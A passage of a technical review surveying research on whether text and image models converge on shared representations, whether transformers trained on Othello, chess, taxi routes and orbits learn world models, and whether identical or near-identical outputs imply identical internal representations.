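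Even with good captions, text and image models had a similarity score only a little above 0.3, while two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. These figures come from 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so they don't cover the finer comparisons in which the score fell sharply. The reply supports the claim that better language models become more similar to image models in broad outline, but it doesn't show that they will end up the same.

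CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that OpenAI trained together so that each picture's vector matches its caption's. Yet the best pairs of separately trained models scored higher than CLIP's two encoders. This makes the score hard to interpret, because the number of neighbours two models have in common doesn't establish whether their vectors match.

### Differences in the data

More training may not close the gap if the data causes it. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found two city photographs that an image model rates as nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.96. One caption mentions red double-decker buses and the other an old building with a spire, and a text model gives the captions a similarity of 0.44. Two photographs of small birds on branches have a caption similarity of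 0.97 but an image similarity of −0.06. The image and caption similarities differ by more than 0.4 in about 2% of the pairs they examined.

They also report that similarities differ about three times as much between an image model and a text model as between two models of the same kind. This figure is weak evidence because the same-kind pairs were small and large versions of the same model. By the same measure, DINOv3 differs more than three times as much from CLIP's image encoder as from a text model. The measure seems to depend heavily on how spread out each model's similarities are.

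Gideoni and colleagues' test with analogies is more convincing. In many text models, the vector for "queen" minus "king" plus "man" is close to the vector for "woman". They collected photographs for 746 concepts and tried 15,455 analogies. The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model and less than 45% of the time for every image model. Countries and cities are hard to photograph, and a picture of Paris doesn't show that it is a capital.

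From this they argue that no linear map can translate between the two representations. They prove that such a map exists only if every sum that holds exactly among one model's vectors also holds in the other. But real analogies hold only approximately, and 746 vectors that each contain more than 746 numbers need not obey any exact sum. So a linear map may fit these concepts, but we would expect it to do badly on new ones. The prediction that the mismatch will persist at any scale is also an inference from the data, since nobody has trained the larger models. It is a good inference where one kind of data lacks the information, but a weaker one where better captions or videos could supply it.

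### When separately trained models must agree

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that, under certain conditions, models trained on different kinds of data learn the same representation. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns from pairs of inputs that belong together, such as two photographs of one scene. Training moves the vectors that the network gives to paired inputs closer together, and keeps the vectors as a whole spread out so that the network can't give every input the same one.

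Suppose the world has a finite number of states z. A camera turns each state into a picture and a writer turns it into a text, and no two states produce the same picture or the same text. Suppose also that the pictures and the texts are paired in the same way, so that if beach and harbour form a pair in 5% of the picture data, they do so in 5% of the text data. We can then replace every picture and every text with the name of its state. The two training problems become identical, because training depends only on which states go together and how often. If the problem has only one best solution h(z), apart from rotations, then

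image model's vector for z = Q₁ h(z)
text model's vector for z = Q₂ h(z)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are rotations, possibly with a reflection. These leave every distance unchanged, so the two models would have a neighbour score of 1. The theorem doesn't say which rotation connects them, much as the ring of compass words didn't show which way north is. A modest number of matched pictures and texts is enough to find it.

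These conditions are hard to meet. Real captions rarely give enough detail to identify a scene, and the worlds with swapped colour experiences violate the assumption because different states produce the same text. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the mismatch stays small when the pairs in the two kinds of data differ only slightly, but they find that the wrong sort of pair makes the match worse. For example, two halves of one document share an author's choice of words, and two crops of one photograph share its lighting. A network can use part of its vectors to record these shared features, and no rotation will match that part with anything in the other model.

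In their analysis, next-token prediction is a case of this, because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect ordinary language models to converge with image models. A small text JEPA trained on pairs of texts about the same scene became as similar to DINOv2 after 21.6 million training samples as a model trained on next-token prediction did after 900 million. A larger JEPA reached a neighbour score of 0.184 on the easy test with 1,024 items, compared with 0.154 for the far bigger language model Qwen2.5-72B. Both scores are far below 1. The pairing also provides information that isn't in either text alone, because it shows that both describe the same scene.

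### Does the similarity do anything?

All these scores compare what models represent. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether models also use similar structures in similar ways. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation between the directions in Llama-3.1-8B, which learned only from text, and those in Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images. The fit used 1,446 words, excluding "dog" and "elephant". They then rotated the difference between Llama's directions for "elephant" and "dog" and applied it to Qwen's activations for a photograph of a dog. Qwen answered "elephant".

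Qwen3-VL had learned from images and text together, which might explain the match, so the researchers tried image classifiers that had never processed text. When they rotated a word's direction from a language model into such a classifier, it raised the score of the corresponding category above almost all others. Transfer from the classifiers to the language model also worked. This is better evidence of a common structure than any neighbour score, because it shows that the structure affects what the models do. However, the evidence concerns categories, and people chose the 1,000 that the classifiers learned.

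### Adding images to a language model

If learning from images changes how a model represents text, a vision-language model should represent text differently from the language model it was built from. Developers often make a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder to a finished language model and training the combined model to answer questions about pictures. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) compared the text-only Qwen 2.5 with its vision-language version, and the text-only Mistral Nemo with Pixtral, which was built from it.

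Researchers wrote programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, shuffled the lines, and asked models how many of each shape there were. Both shapes have four corners, so a model has to work out the angles to tell them apart. The vision-language models did well when given the finished drawing, but when given only the program, they did about as badly as the text-only models they were built from, with or without worked examples and written reasoning.

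Probes gave the same result. They predicted the number of rectangles from the activations better than chance, and better than probes on an untrained network, but about equally well for the text-only and image-trained versions. Matching each program's activations with DINOv2's representation of the drawing was also about equally easy for both versions. The text-only models already represented some visual structure, and training on images did not noticeably add to it.

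Singh and colleagues trained a copy of the vision-language model to produce, from the program alone, the activations it would have had if it had also been given the drawing. The copy then counted shapes better, even in drawings more complex than those it had trained on, although this training included nothing about counting. Ordinary training on questions about pictures does little to reward a model for representing a picture when it is given only text.

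This evidence comes from one artificial task and two families of models, and a model that learns from text and images together from the start might behave differently. GPT-4's better ratings of how much people experience things through sight may be an example, if training on images improved them. But Gideoni and colleagues report a related failure, in which a vision-language model may not recognise a concept that its image encoder and language model have both learned if the concept was missing from the data used to join them.

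### What the kind of data settles

Models can also form similar representations despite learning from different kinds of data. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated robot to carry out 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key". It learned the words only through the movements they called for. Its representations of the instructions resembled those of the language models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek nearly as closely as those three models' representations resembled one another. They were less similar to those of CLIP, which had learned from images. All the instructions combine a few actions, colours and objects, so the similarity may reflect little more than the models' ability to tell these apart.

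*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but finds no reason to conclude that they are converging on an underlying reality. The evidence supports this caution. If we know that a large model learned only from text, we can expect its broad categories to resemble an image model's, and we know they didn't come from photographs. But we can't tell from this how it arranges individual things, or whether its categories reflect the world or the way people divide it up. Knowing that a model also learned from images doesn't settle these questions either, or tell us whether it uses anything visual when it reads text.

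## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the process behind its data?

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A game can be recorded as a list of squares in the order the players filled them. The list leaves out colours and captures, but whether a square is a legal next move depends on the whole board. A program that reads only such lists and always names a legal next square therefore seems to have learned how the game works.

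Researchers say that a program has a world model if it internally represents the states and rules of the process that produced its data, and uses that representation. No one has a list of the states of the process behind ordinary text, so researchers test the idea on games, maps and orbits, where they know the states and rules exactly.

### Reading and changing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its 60 tokens stood for the squares where players can put a disc, and nothing in its design indicated which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a model without the quarter of possible games that begin with a particular opening move. Its error rate was still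 only 0.02%, so the accuracy didn't come simply from memorising games.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

The linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled the discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe can read the board if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "theirs" and white is to move. Working out the colour therefore requires an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute.

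To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues changed one disc in its activations and checked its next move. They adjusted the activation vector x in small steps until the probe reported the altered board:

new x = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error on the altered board)

where α sets the size of the step. They repeated this in each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise bring back information about the original board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal ones it included. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it.

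The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned what to do on those boards by memorising games, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from a representation of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board.

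### Robots in Bizarro World

A powerful probe might calculate the board itself from a list of moves stored in the activations. The untrained network is only a partial check on this, because a trained network may store the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a better control in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

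Their model learned from puzzles about a robot in a simulated world. Each training text gave examples of what a program should achieve, then a program that achieves it, but left out the robot's movements along the way. According to MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, the model wrote correct programs 92.4% of the time after training on over a million random puzzles. A probe could follow the robot's movements as the model wrote each instruction. In the second half of training, the probe's accuracy rose along with the share of correct programs.

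For the control, the researchers swapped the meanings of the instructions, so that "up" meant "down", and trained a new probe to read from the activations where the robot would go under the swapped meanings. If the activations contained only the instructions and the first probe had learned to carry them out, the new probe should have done equally well. It did worse, so the activations must have contained information about the robot's original movements. This control measures how much a probe can work out for itself, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control with random labels measures how much it can memorise.

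Jin and Rinard showed that the model contains information about the robot, but not that the model uses this information. Rinard told MIT News that the results are consistent with the model using it to solve the puzzles, but that the experiments were not designed to test this.

### Good directions from a bad map

Othello-GPT's accuracy alone would not have shown that it had a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate why in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a variant of Connect 4. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that always picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that identifies exactly which next tokens are possible in every state will also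 identify which longer sequences are possible. The random program shows that a model can come very close to meeting this condition without tracking the state.

Their tests therefore use longer continuations and need only the model's output probabilities:

- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different states, some continuations are valid after only one of them, and the model should accept those continuations only there.

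A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, here 1%.

The researchers applied the tests to models trained on routes through Manhattan, based on real taxi rides. The map had 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start and a destination, then compass directions such as "east" and "north". Some models learned from shortest routes, others from random walks. Detours in the last two rows are random legal turns that the researchers substituted for the model's own.

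| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Top next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall; 1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

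The shortest-route model found the true shortest route between 97% of new pairs of places. A taxi driver could have used it as long as no roads were closed.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions. It had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The model's mistakes therefore weren't just random errors in using a correct map.

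This map makes the random-walk model look worse than it was, since its routes were still valid 97% of the time when half of the turns were detours. The shortest-route model failed partly because of its data. Shortest routes never include a turn that leads away from the destination, even where a street exists. A model that gives such a turn almost no probability is doing its training task well, but the distinction test may count the street as missing.

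Othello shows the same effect. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and the other on about 110,000 championship games. The random-game version did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly after detours. The championship version did badly on both and failed at the first detour. Experts rarely play terrible legal moves, so their games don't show the difference between a terrible move and an illegal one.

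Even training on random games may not fully teach a model the rules of chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on chess games. Those trained on the most data made legal moves in 99.75% to 99.98% of test positions. They then had each model play against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The program provoked an illegal move in 97% of its games against the model trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games.

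Balogh and Jelasity also tried to provoke illegal moves by choosing positions in which a probe misread the board. Of the illegal moves the same model then made, only 14% would have been legal on the board the probe read. So the activations usually contained enough information to rule the move out, but the model played it anyway. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board their probes read plays no causal role in most of their models. That may be too strong, because they probed only the last layer, which may still hold information the model used in earlier layers. Li and colleagues had to edit the board representation from a middle layer onwards to change Othello-GPT's moves.

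### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravitational force, which he could also use to calculate other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned such a law.

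Their method is called an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations. A few examples always fit many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of these rules over others. If a model has learned the states of a process, it should prefer rules that depend on those states. The procedure for Othello is:

1. Assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random.
2. Train a copy of the model to give the right number for 100 move lists, and record its answers for other lists.
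3. Repeat with 100 different assignments.
4. Compare the answers for pairs of move lists.

Two scores summarise the result, which the researchers rescale so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

respecting states = P(same answer | same board)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that had seen no Othello games before learning the new task scored 0.71 and 0.84. The training had therefore not made the transformer more likely to generalise based on the board.

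For the orbits, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which according to Newton is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After seeing the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the model still predicted the other forces badly.

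In a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. An orbit says little about a planet's mass, because light and heavy planets follow practically the same path. But the model also received two true forces from every test orbit, which left distance as the only thing that changed along the orbit. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, such as

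F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

and none of them was Newton's law. A much simpler method, which looked up the two most similar known cases using the true masses and distances, gave predictions from which the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

These formulas show that the model's predictions don't follow Newton's law. It is less clear that they show what the model does instead, because the search returns a formula for any set of bad predictions, and a slightly different set may produce a very different formula. The paper's suggestion that the model behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample is therefore less certain.

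The researchers have a better idea of what the Othello model relies on. Different boards can have the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones, so it tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. The transformer of Shai and colleagues, by contrast, kept distinctions that next-token prediction didn't need.

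Some information about the board did transfer to new tasks. When the researchers trained the Othello transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without Othello training, according to the paper's tables. So a low score on the inductive bias probe doesn't rule out useful knowledge of the state.

### Two positions or a hundred

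Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the orbit model failed because of its design. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token with a random initial vector, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit fell into four blurry clumps. A model that represented space this poorly would have difficulty calculating distances, let alone forces.

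Giving the model coordinates as ordinary numbers solves this problem, but small errors then build up from one prediction to the next until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to predict from slightly wrong positions. It then predicted orbits more accurately than models that used tokens.

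It still didn't represent forces precisely until they limited how far back it could look. In Newtonian mechanics, two positions are enough to predict the next one if the force is known. For short time steps Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

In their simulations, Δt is 0.2 and the sun always pulls a planet at distance 1 with an acceleration of 1. Suppose a planet was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0), with the sun at (0, 0). The acceleration is (−1, 0), so the next position is

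(2 − 0.98 − 0.04, 0 + 0.20) = (0.98, 0.20)

which is where a circular orbit would take it.

When the transformer's context was limited to the last two positions, linear probes recovered the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999, and the ellipse's dimensions and orientation with an R² of about 0.9. With a context of 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The researchers call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian model made better predictions, so choosing by accuracy would favour the model that represents forces less precisely.

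The evidence for a Newtonian mechanism is not conclusive. Liu and colleagues used only probes and didn't change the represented force to see whether the predicted orbit changed. The formula above also works backwards:

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

A linear probe can therefore recover the approximate acceleration from a model that encodes all three positions, even if the model didn't use a force to predict the next position.

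The task was also easier than the original because every sun in Liu and colleagues' simulations had the same pull, while Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass. If the pull is unknown, two positions can't determine the next one, because they fit both a strong pull and a weak one. Choosing the right number of positions therefore still requires knowing something about the physics, although Liu and colleagues present the two-position limit as a simple, general assumption of locality.

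Their reply shows that design affects what a transformer represents, so the earlier model's failure doesn't prove that transformers in general can't learn Newtonian mechanics. But they didn't repeat the test that model failed, which was predicting forces from what it had learned about orbits.

### A grid that models can't use

The experiments with Othello and orbits show that we need to ask which tasks a model can use information for, as well as whether it carries and uses that information. A model may use information for the task it was trained on, as Othello-GPT uses the board to choose legal moves, but be unable to use it for a new task, such as calculating forces after being trained to predict orbits.

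In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied the same distinction in large language models that learn a structure from a prompt. They call information inert for a task if it can be decoded from the model but the model doesn't use it for that task, and deployable if it affects the response.

Lepori and colleagues begin their prompts with a random walk on a hidden grid. Each square has an ordinary word, such as "city", and the words are unrelated to each other. The prompt lists them in the order the walk visits them. Park and colleagues had already shown that language models gradually arrange their representations of such words in a layout like the grid's. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and for OLMo-2-13b, another open model.

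They first asked for the next word in the walk. The models could usually name a neighbouring word if they continued the walk directly. But they did poorly when the walk was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. The representations matched the grid about equally well in both cases, so a poorer representation can't explain the difference.

The second task required the model to use the grid in a new way. After the walk, the model was given pairs of words that followed a rule, for example that the second word is two squares below the first. If the first word was "city", the second might be "wing". The model then had to apply the rule to another word.

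On four-by-four grids, the open models were right about 40% of the time, whether the rule was one step down or two. For the one-step rule, this is only slightly better than picking a word that appeared next to the first one in the walk, which gives 33%. When the prompt instead listed the coordinates of every word, some models got more than 75% right. They could therefore often learn the rule from examples, and their main difficulty was using a grid they had to infer. Representations of the same words also matched the grid less well in the examples than during the walk.

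Lepori and colleagues conclude that these representations are "largely inert". The two-step result suggests that they aren't entirely inert, because the correct word never comes directly after the first one in the walk, and a random guess among 16 words would be right about 6% of the time. The models may sometimes use the represented grid, or they may trace the two steps in the text of the walk. The researchers didn't change the represented grid to find out which.

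They also tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both generally did better than the open models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost always right when the prompt described the grid explicitly. When asked what structure lay behind a walk, they mentioned a grid of the right size often but not always. Telling the models the grid's size in advance helped, but they still made mistakes.

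Writing out the reasoning didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better when the researchers switched its reasoning off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when they limited its reasoning. Outsiders can't read these models' activations, so they can't tell whether the models failed to represent the grid or represented it and didn't use it.

### From small models to chatbots

The models trained on Othello, chess, taxi routes and orbits are small by current standards, and most of them learned from artificial sequences of a single kind. Some of the findings still apply to models of any size. A high rate of valid next tokens can't establish that a model tracks the state, because the random Connect 4 program achieves a high rate without tracking anything. A successful probe also can't establish that a model can use the information the probe finds on a new task.

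The failures are harder to generalise to large language models. An orbit model only has to predict positions, so its training doesn't reward it for representing forces in a form that other tasks can use. A large language model has to continue travel guides, weather reports and history books that all depend on where Paris is. This variety could plausibly lead it to represent information in a form that works across many tasks, but none of these experiments tests whether it does.

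The few direct tests on large models have given mixed results. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. The study also tested the models on pairs of different clue sets that leave the same arrangements possible. A model should allow the same further clues after either set, but GPT-4's compression score on this test was only 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53.

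In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most predictions were poor, although Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data. But the researchers called the values "outcomes" in the prompt and didn't tell the models that they were forces. The test therefore shows that the models failed to recognise when the law applied, but provides little evidence about whether they could have applied it if told to.

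All of these language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Anyone with access to a model's output probabilities can repeat the compression and distinction tests, but only for a process whose rules are known.

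## If two models give the same outputs, are they the same inside?

Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, together with their connections, changes the network's parameters but not its behaviour. Outputs therefore can't reveal all of a model's parameters, but they may still reveal its representations. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that a language model's outputs largely reveal its last-layer representations if the observer knows every probability the model assigns.

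### Different vectors, equal products

A language model computes a vector f(x) at the end of prompt x. It turns this vector into logits using a table that has a row g(y) for each token y. The logit of y is the dot product f(x)·g(y), so the softmax makes p(y | x) proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)).

Suppose that f(x) is (2, 1) for "The capital of France is", and that the row for "Paris" is (1, 3). The logit of "Paris" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. A second model has the vector (4, 0.5) for the same prompt and the row (0.5, 6) for "Paris". Its logit is 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 6, which is also 5. If the second model doubles the first number and halves the second for every prompt, and does the opposite for every token, all its logits match those of the first. The same works for any matrix A that has an inverse:

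f′(x) = A f(x)

g′(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g(y)

These two models give the same output for every prompt, but the distances between their representations differ. In the first model, a prompt at (2, 1) is nearer to one at (3.5, 1) than to one at (2, 3), with distances of 1.5 and 2. In the second model, the distances between the same prompts are 3 and 1, so the order reverses. A score that counts shared nearest neighbours, like the one Huh and colleagues used for text and image models, could therefore fall below 1 for two models with identical outputs. A linear probe would work equally well on both, since fitting the probe can compensate for A.

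### When outputs determine the last layer

According to Roeder and colleagues' theorem, such matrices are the only freedom left. The proof compares pairs of tokens. Dividing the probability of "Paris" by that of "Lyon" cancels the sum in the softmax, and taking the logarithm gives

log p(Paris | x) − log p(Lyon | x) = (g(Paris) − g(Lyon))·f(x)

If two models assign the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both, so the right side must be too. Each pair of tokens gives one equation about f(x). If the vectors have M numbers, M suitable pairs give enough equations to calculate one model's f(x) from the other's. The same pairs work for every prompt, so one model's f(x) is always the other's multiplied by the same matrix A.

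The theorem requires the M differences between token rows to point in independent directions (the diversity condition), which takes at least M + 1 tokens. Language models have plenty. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in each vector.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, dropped the diversity condition and allowed the two models to have vectors of different lengths. Suppose a third model represents the prompt as (2, 1, 7) and "Paris" as (1, 3, 0), and every other token also has a 0 in third place. The logit for "Paris" is still 5, and it would still be 5 if the 7 were a 90. The prompt's third number could record whether the user had been polite. A probe could read it, but no output would depend on it. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models with the same probabilities match, up to a linear map, in the part of their vectors that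 affects the probabilities, but the outputs don't constrain the rest.

Marconato and colleagues apply the theorem to some well-known linear patterns. In many models, for example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, if one model has such a pattern, so does every model with the same probabilities. They offer this as a possible explanation of why so many language models share these patterns. It can be only part of the explanation, because the theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, which two separately trained models practically never have.

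The theorem also doesn't constrain how a model produces f(x). A machine that looked up f(x) in a giant table, like the one Block imagined, would satisfy it as well as a transformer does.

### Nearly equal outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked what follows if two models' probabilities are nearly equal. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one prompt is

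KL = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / p′(y))

and equals 0 if p and p′ are the same. They proved that the KL divergence can be as small as one likes while the two models' representations stay far from any linear match.

Their construction rearranges the tokens. A simplified version has five cities evenly spaced on a circle, with token rows of length 20. When the answer is a certain city, f(x) has length 1 and points straight at it. In model 1, the order round the circle is Paris, Lyon, Rome, Oslo, Cairo. In model 2, it is Paris, Oslo, Lyon, Cairo, Rome. When the answer is Paris, the logits are:

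| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 20 | 20 |
| Lyon | 6.2 | −16.2 |
| Cairo | 6.2 | −16.2 |
| Rome | −16.2 | 6.2 |
| Oslo | −16.2 | 6.2 |

Both models give Paris a probability of 0.999998. Model 1 gives Lyon a probability of about one in a million and model 2 gives it almost zero, so the KL divergence between the models is about 0.00004. Yet cities that are neighbours in one model are not in the other, and no matrix turns one arrangement into the other. Longer token rows would make the KL divergence even smaller without changing f(x).

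This affects the forward inference too. Next-token training lowers the KL divergence between the text's probabilities and the model's. Two models could therefore both score close to the best possible on the same text and still arrange their representations differently. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their proof for near-perfect training assumes that each input has exactly one right answer, but most text can continue in several ways. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, so large models may be less prone to the problem.

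### Nearly equal logits

Lyon's logit differs by more than 22 between the two models, although its probability is tiny in both. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare logits. They first shift each model's logits so that they average zero for every prompt, and then calculate

d² = average over prompts of Σ (logit of y in model 1 − logit of y in model 2)²

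For the five cities, d² is 2,000. A small d² does guarantee similar representations:

similarity ≥ 1 − d² / (M × μ)

Here similarity is an average correlation that equals 1 when a linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. M is again the number of entries in each vector, and μ measures how much the logits vary in the direction where they vary least. For the five cities, M × μ is 1,000, so the bound is −1, which is too low to guarantee any similarity.

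A small KL divergence helps only if no token is very improbable. If every probability is at least τ, then

d² ≤ 4 × (log τ)² / τ × KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000. A KL divergence of 0.0001 then guarantees only that d² is below about 2,300.

The researchers tested the difference with distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. Their teacher sorted pictures of birds into 33 classes with 91% accuracy, and a linear probe on its last layer could identify an attribute of the bird, such as the colour of its crest, with 92% accuracy. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence reached 93% accuracy on the class, but probes on them reached only 6% on the attribute, compared with 3% for guessing. Students trained to match the teacher's logits reached 92% on the class, and probes on them reached 72% to 75% on the attribute.

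These figures probably exaggerate the weakness of KL divergence, because the students trained to minimise it ended up further from the teacher, even in KL divergence, than the students trained to match logits. All the experiments used images or synthetic data, and the researchers leave language models to future work.

### Earlier layers

All these results concern the last layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extended them to earlier layers, with a weaker conclusion. They assume that training has reached its optimum and that this optimum fixes the model's outputs. They also assume that the layers above the one in question never stretch or shrink small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. Two such models then match at that layer, up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with an error of at most

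ε = c × √(2L + L²)

where c doesn't depend on the models. If L is 0, the match is exact. If the later layers stretch distances by up to 10%, the limit is already 0.46c, and if they double them it is 1.73c.

The researchers accept that this condition is hard to test, but note that several popular training techniques push networks towards it. Language models may well violate it. Two prompts can differ in many ways and still call for the same next token, so the later layers presumably shrink some differences to almost nothing.

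Nelson and colleagues also compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. After the best linear map, the average distance between matching representations was 13% of the diameter of the space, compared with 22% when the map could only reorder the axes. They call this agreement excellent. It shows that separate training runs arrive at much the same arrangement, but with an error of 13%, the copies could still differ in many details.

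### Clocks and pizzas

Similar representations can come from different steps. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a clock face with 59 hours, and described two methods the networks used. Both methods start by placing the numbers on a circle.

The clock method adds angles. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum, 390 degrees, is the same as 30, the position of 1. The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For every pair that adds up to 1 on the clock, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, at 15 degrees. The network computes which slice of the circle the midpoint is in.

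If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the logits of a possible answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas usually give the right answer the highest logit. The clock method always gives it a logit of 1, while the pizza method's logit depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. The pizza logit is 0.97 for 7 + 6 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is 0 for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle.

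Real networks combine several circles with different spacings, so that one circle can resolve sums that another can't. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 91% for three circles.

The answers of two accurate networks don't reveal which method each uses, but an observer who sees the logits can look for the extra factor. In a network without learned attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the logits of an isolated circle, and the clock formula for 75%. Clocks and pizzas therefore show that networks with different mechanisms can give the same answers, but not that they can give the same probabilities.

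A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes that these are two algorithms. It describes both as versions of one method, in which each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates and several circles together leave only one. This method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine its remainder after division by 91.

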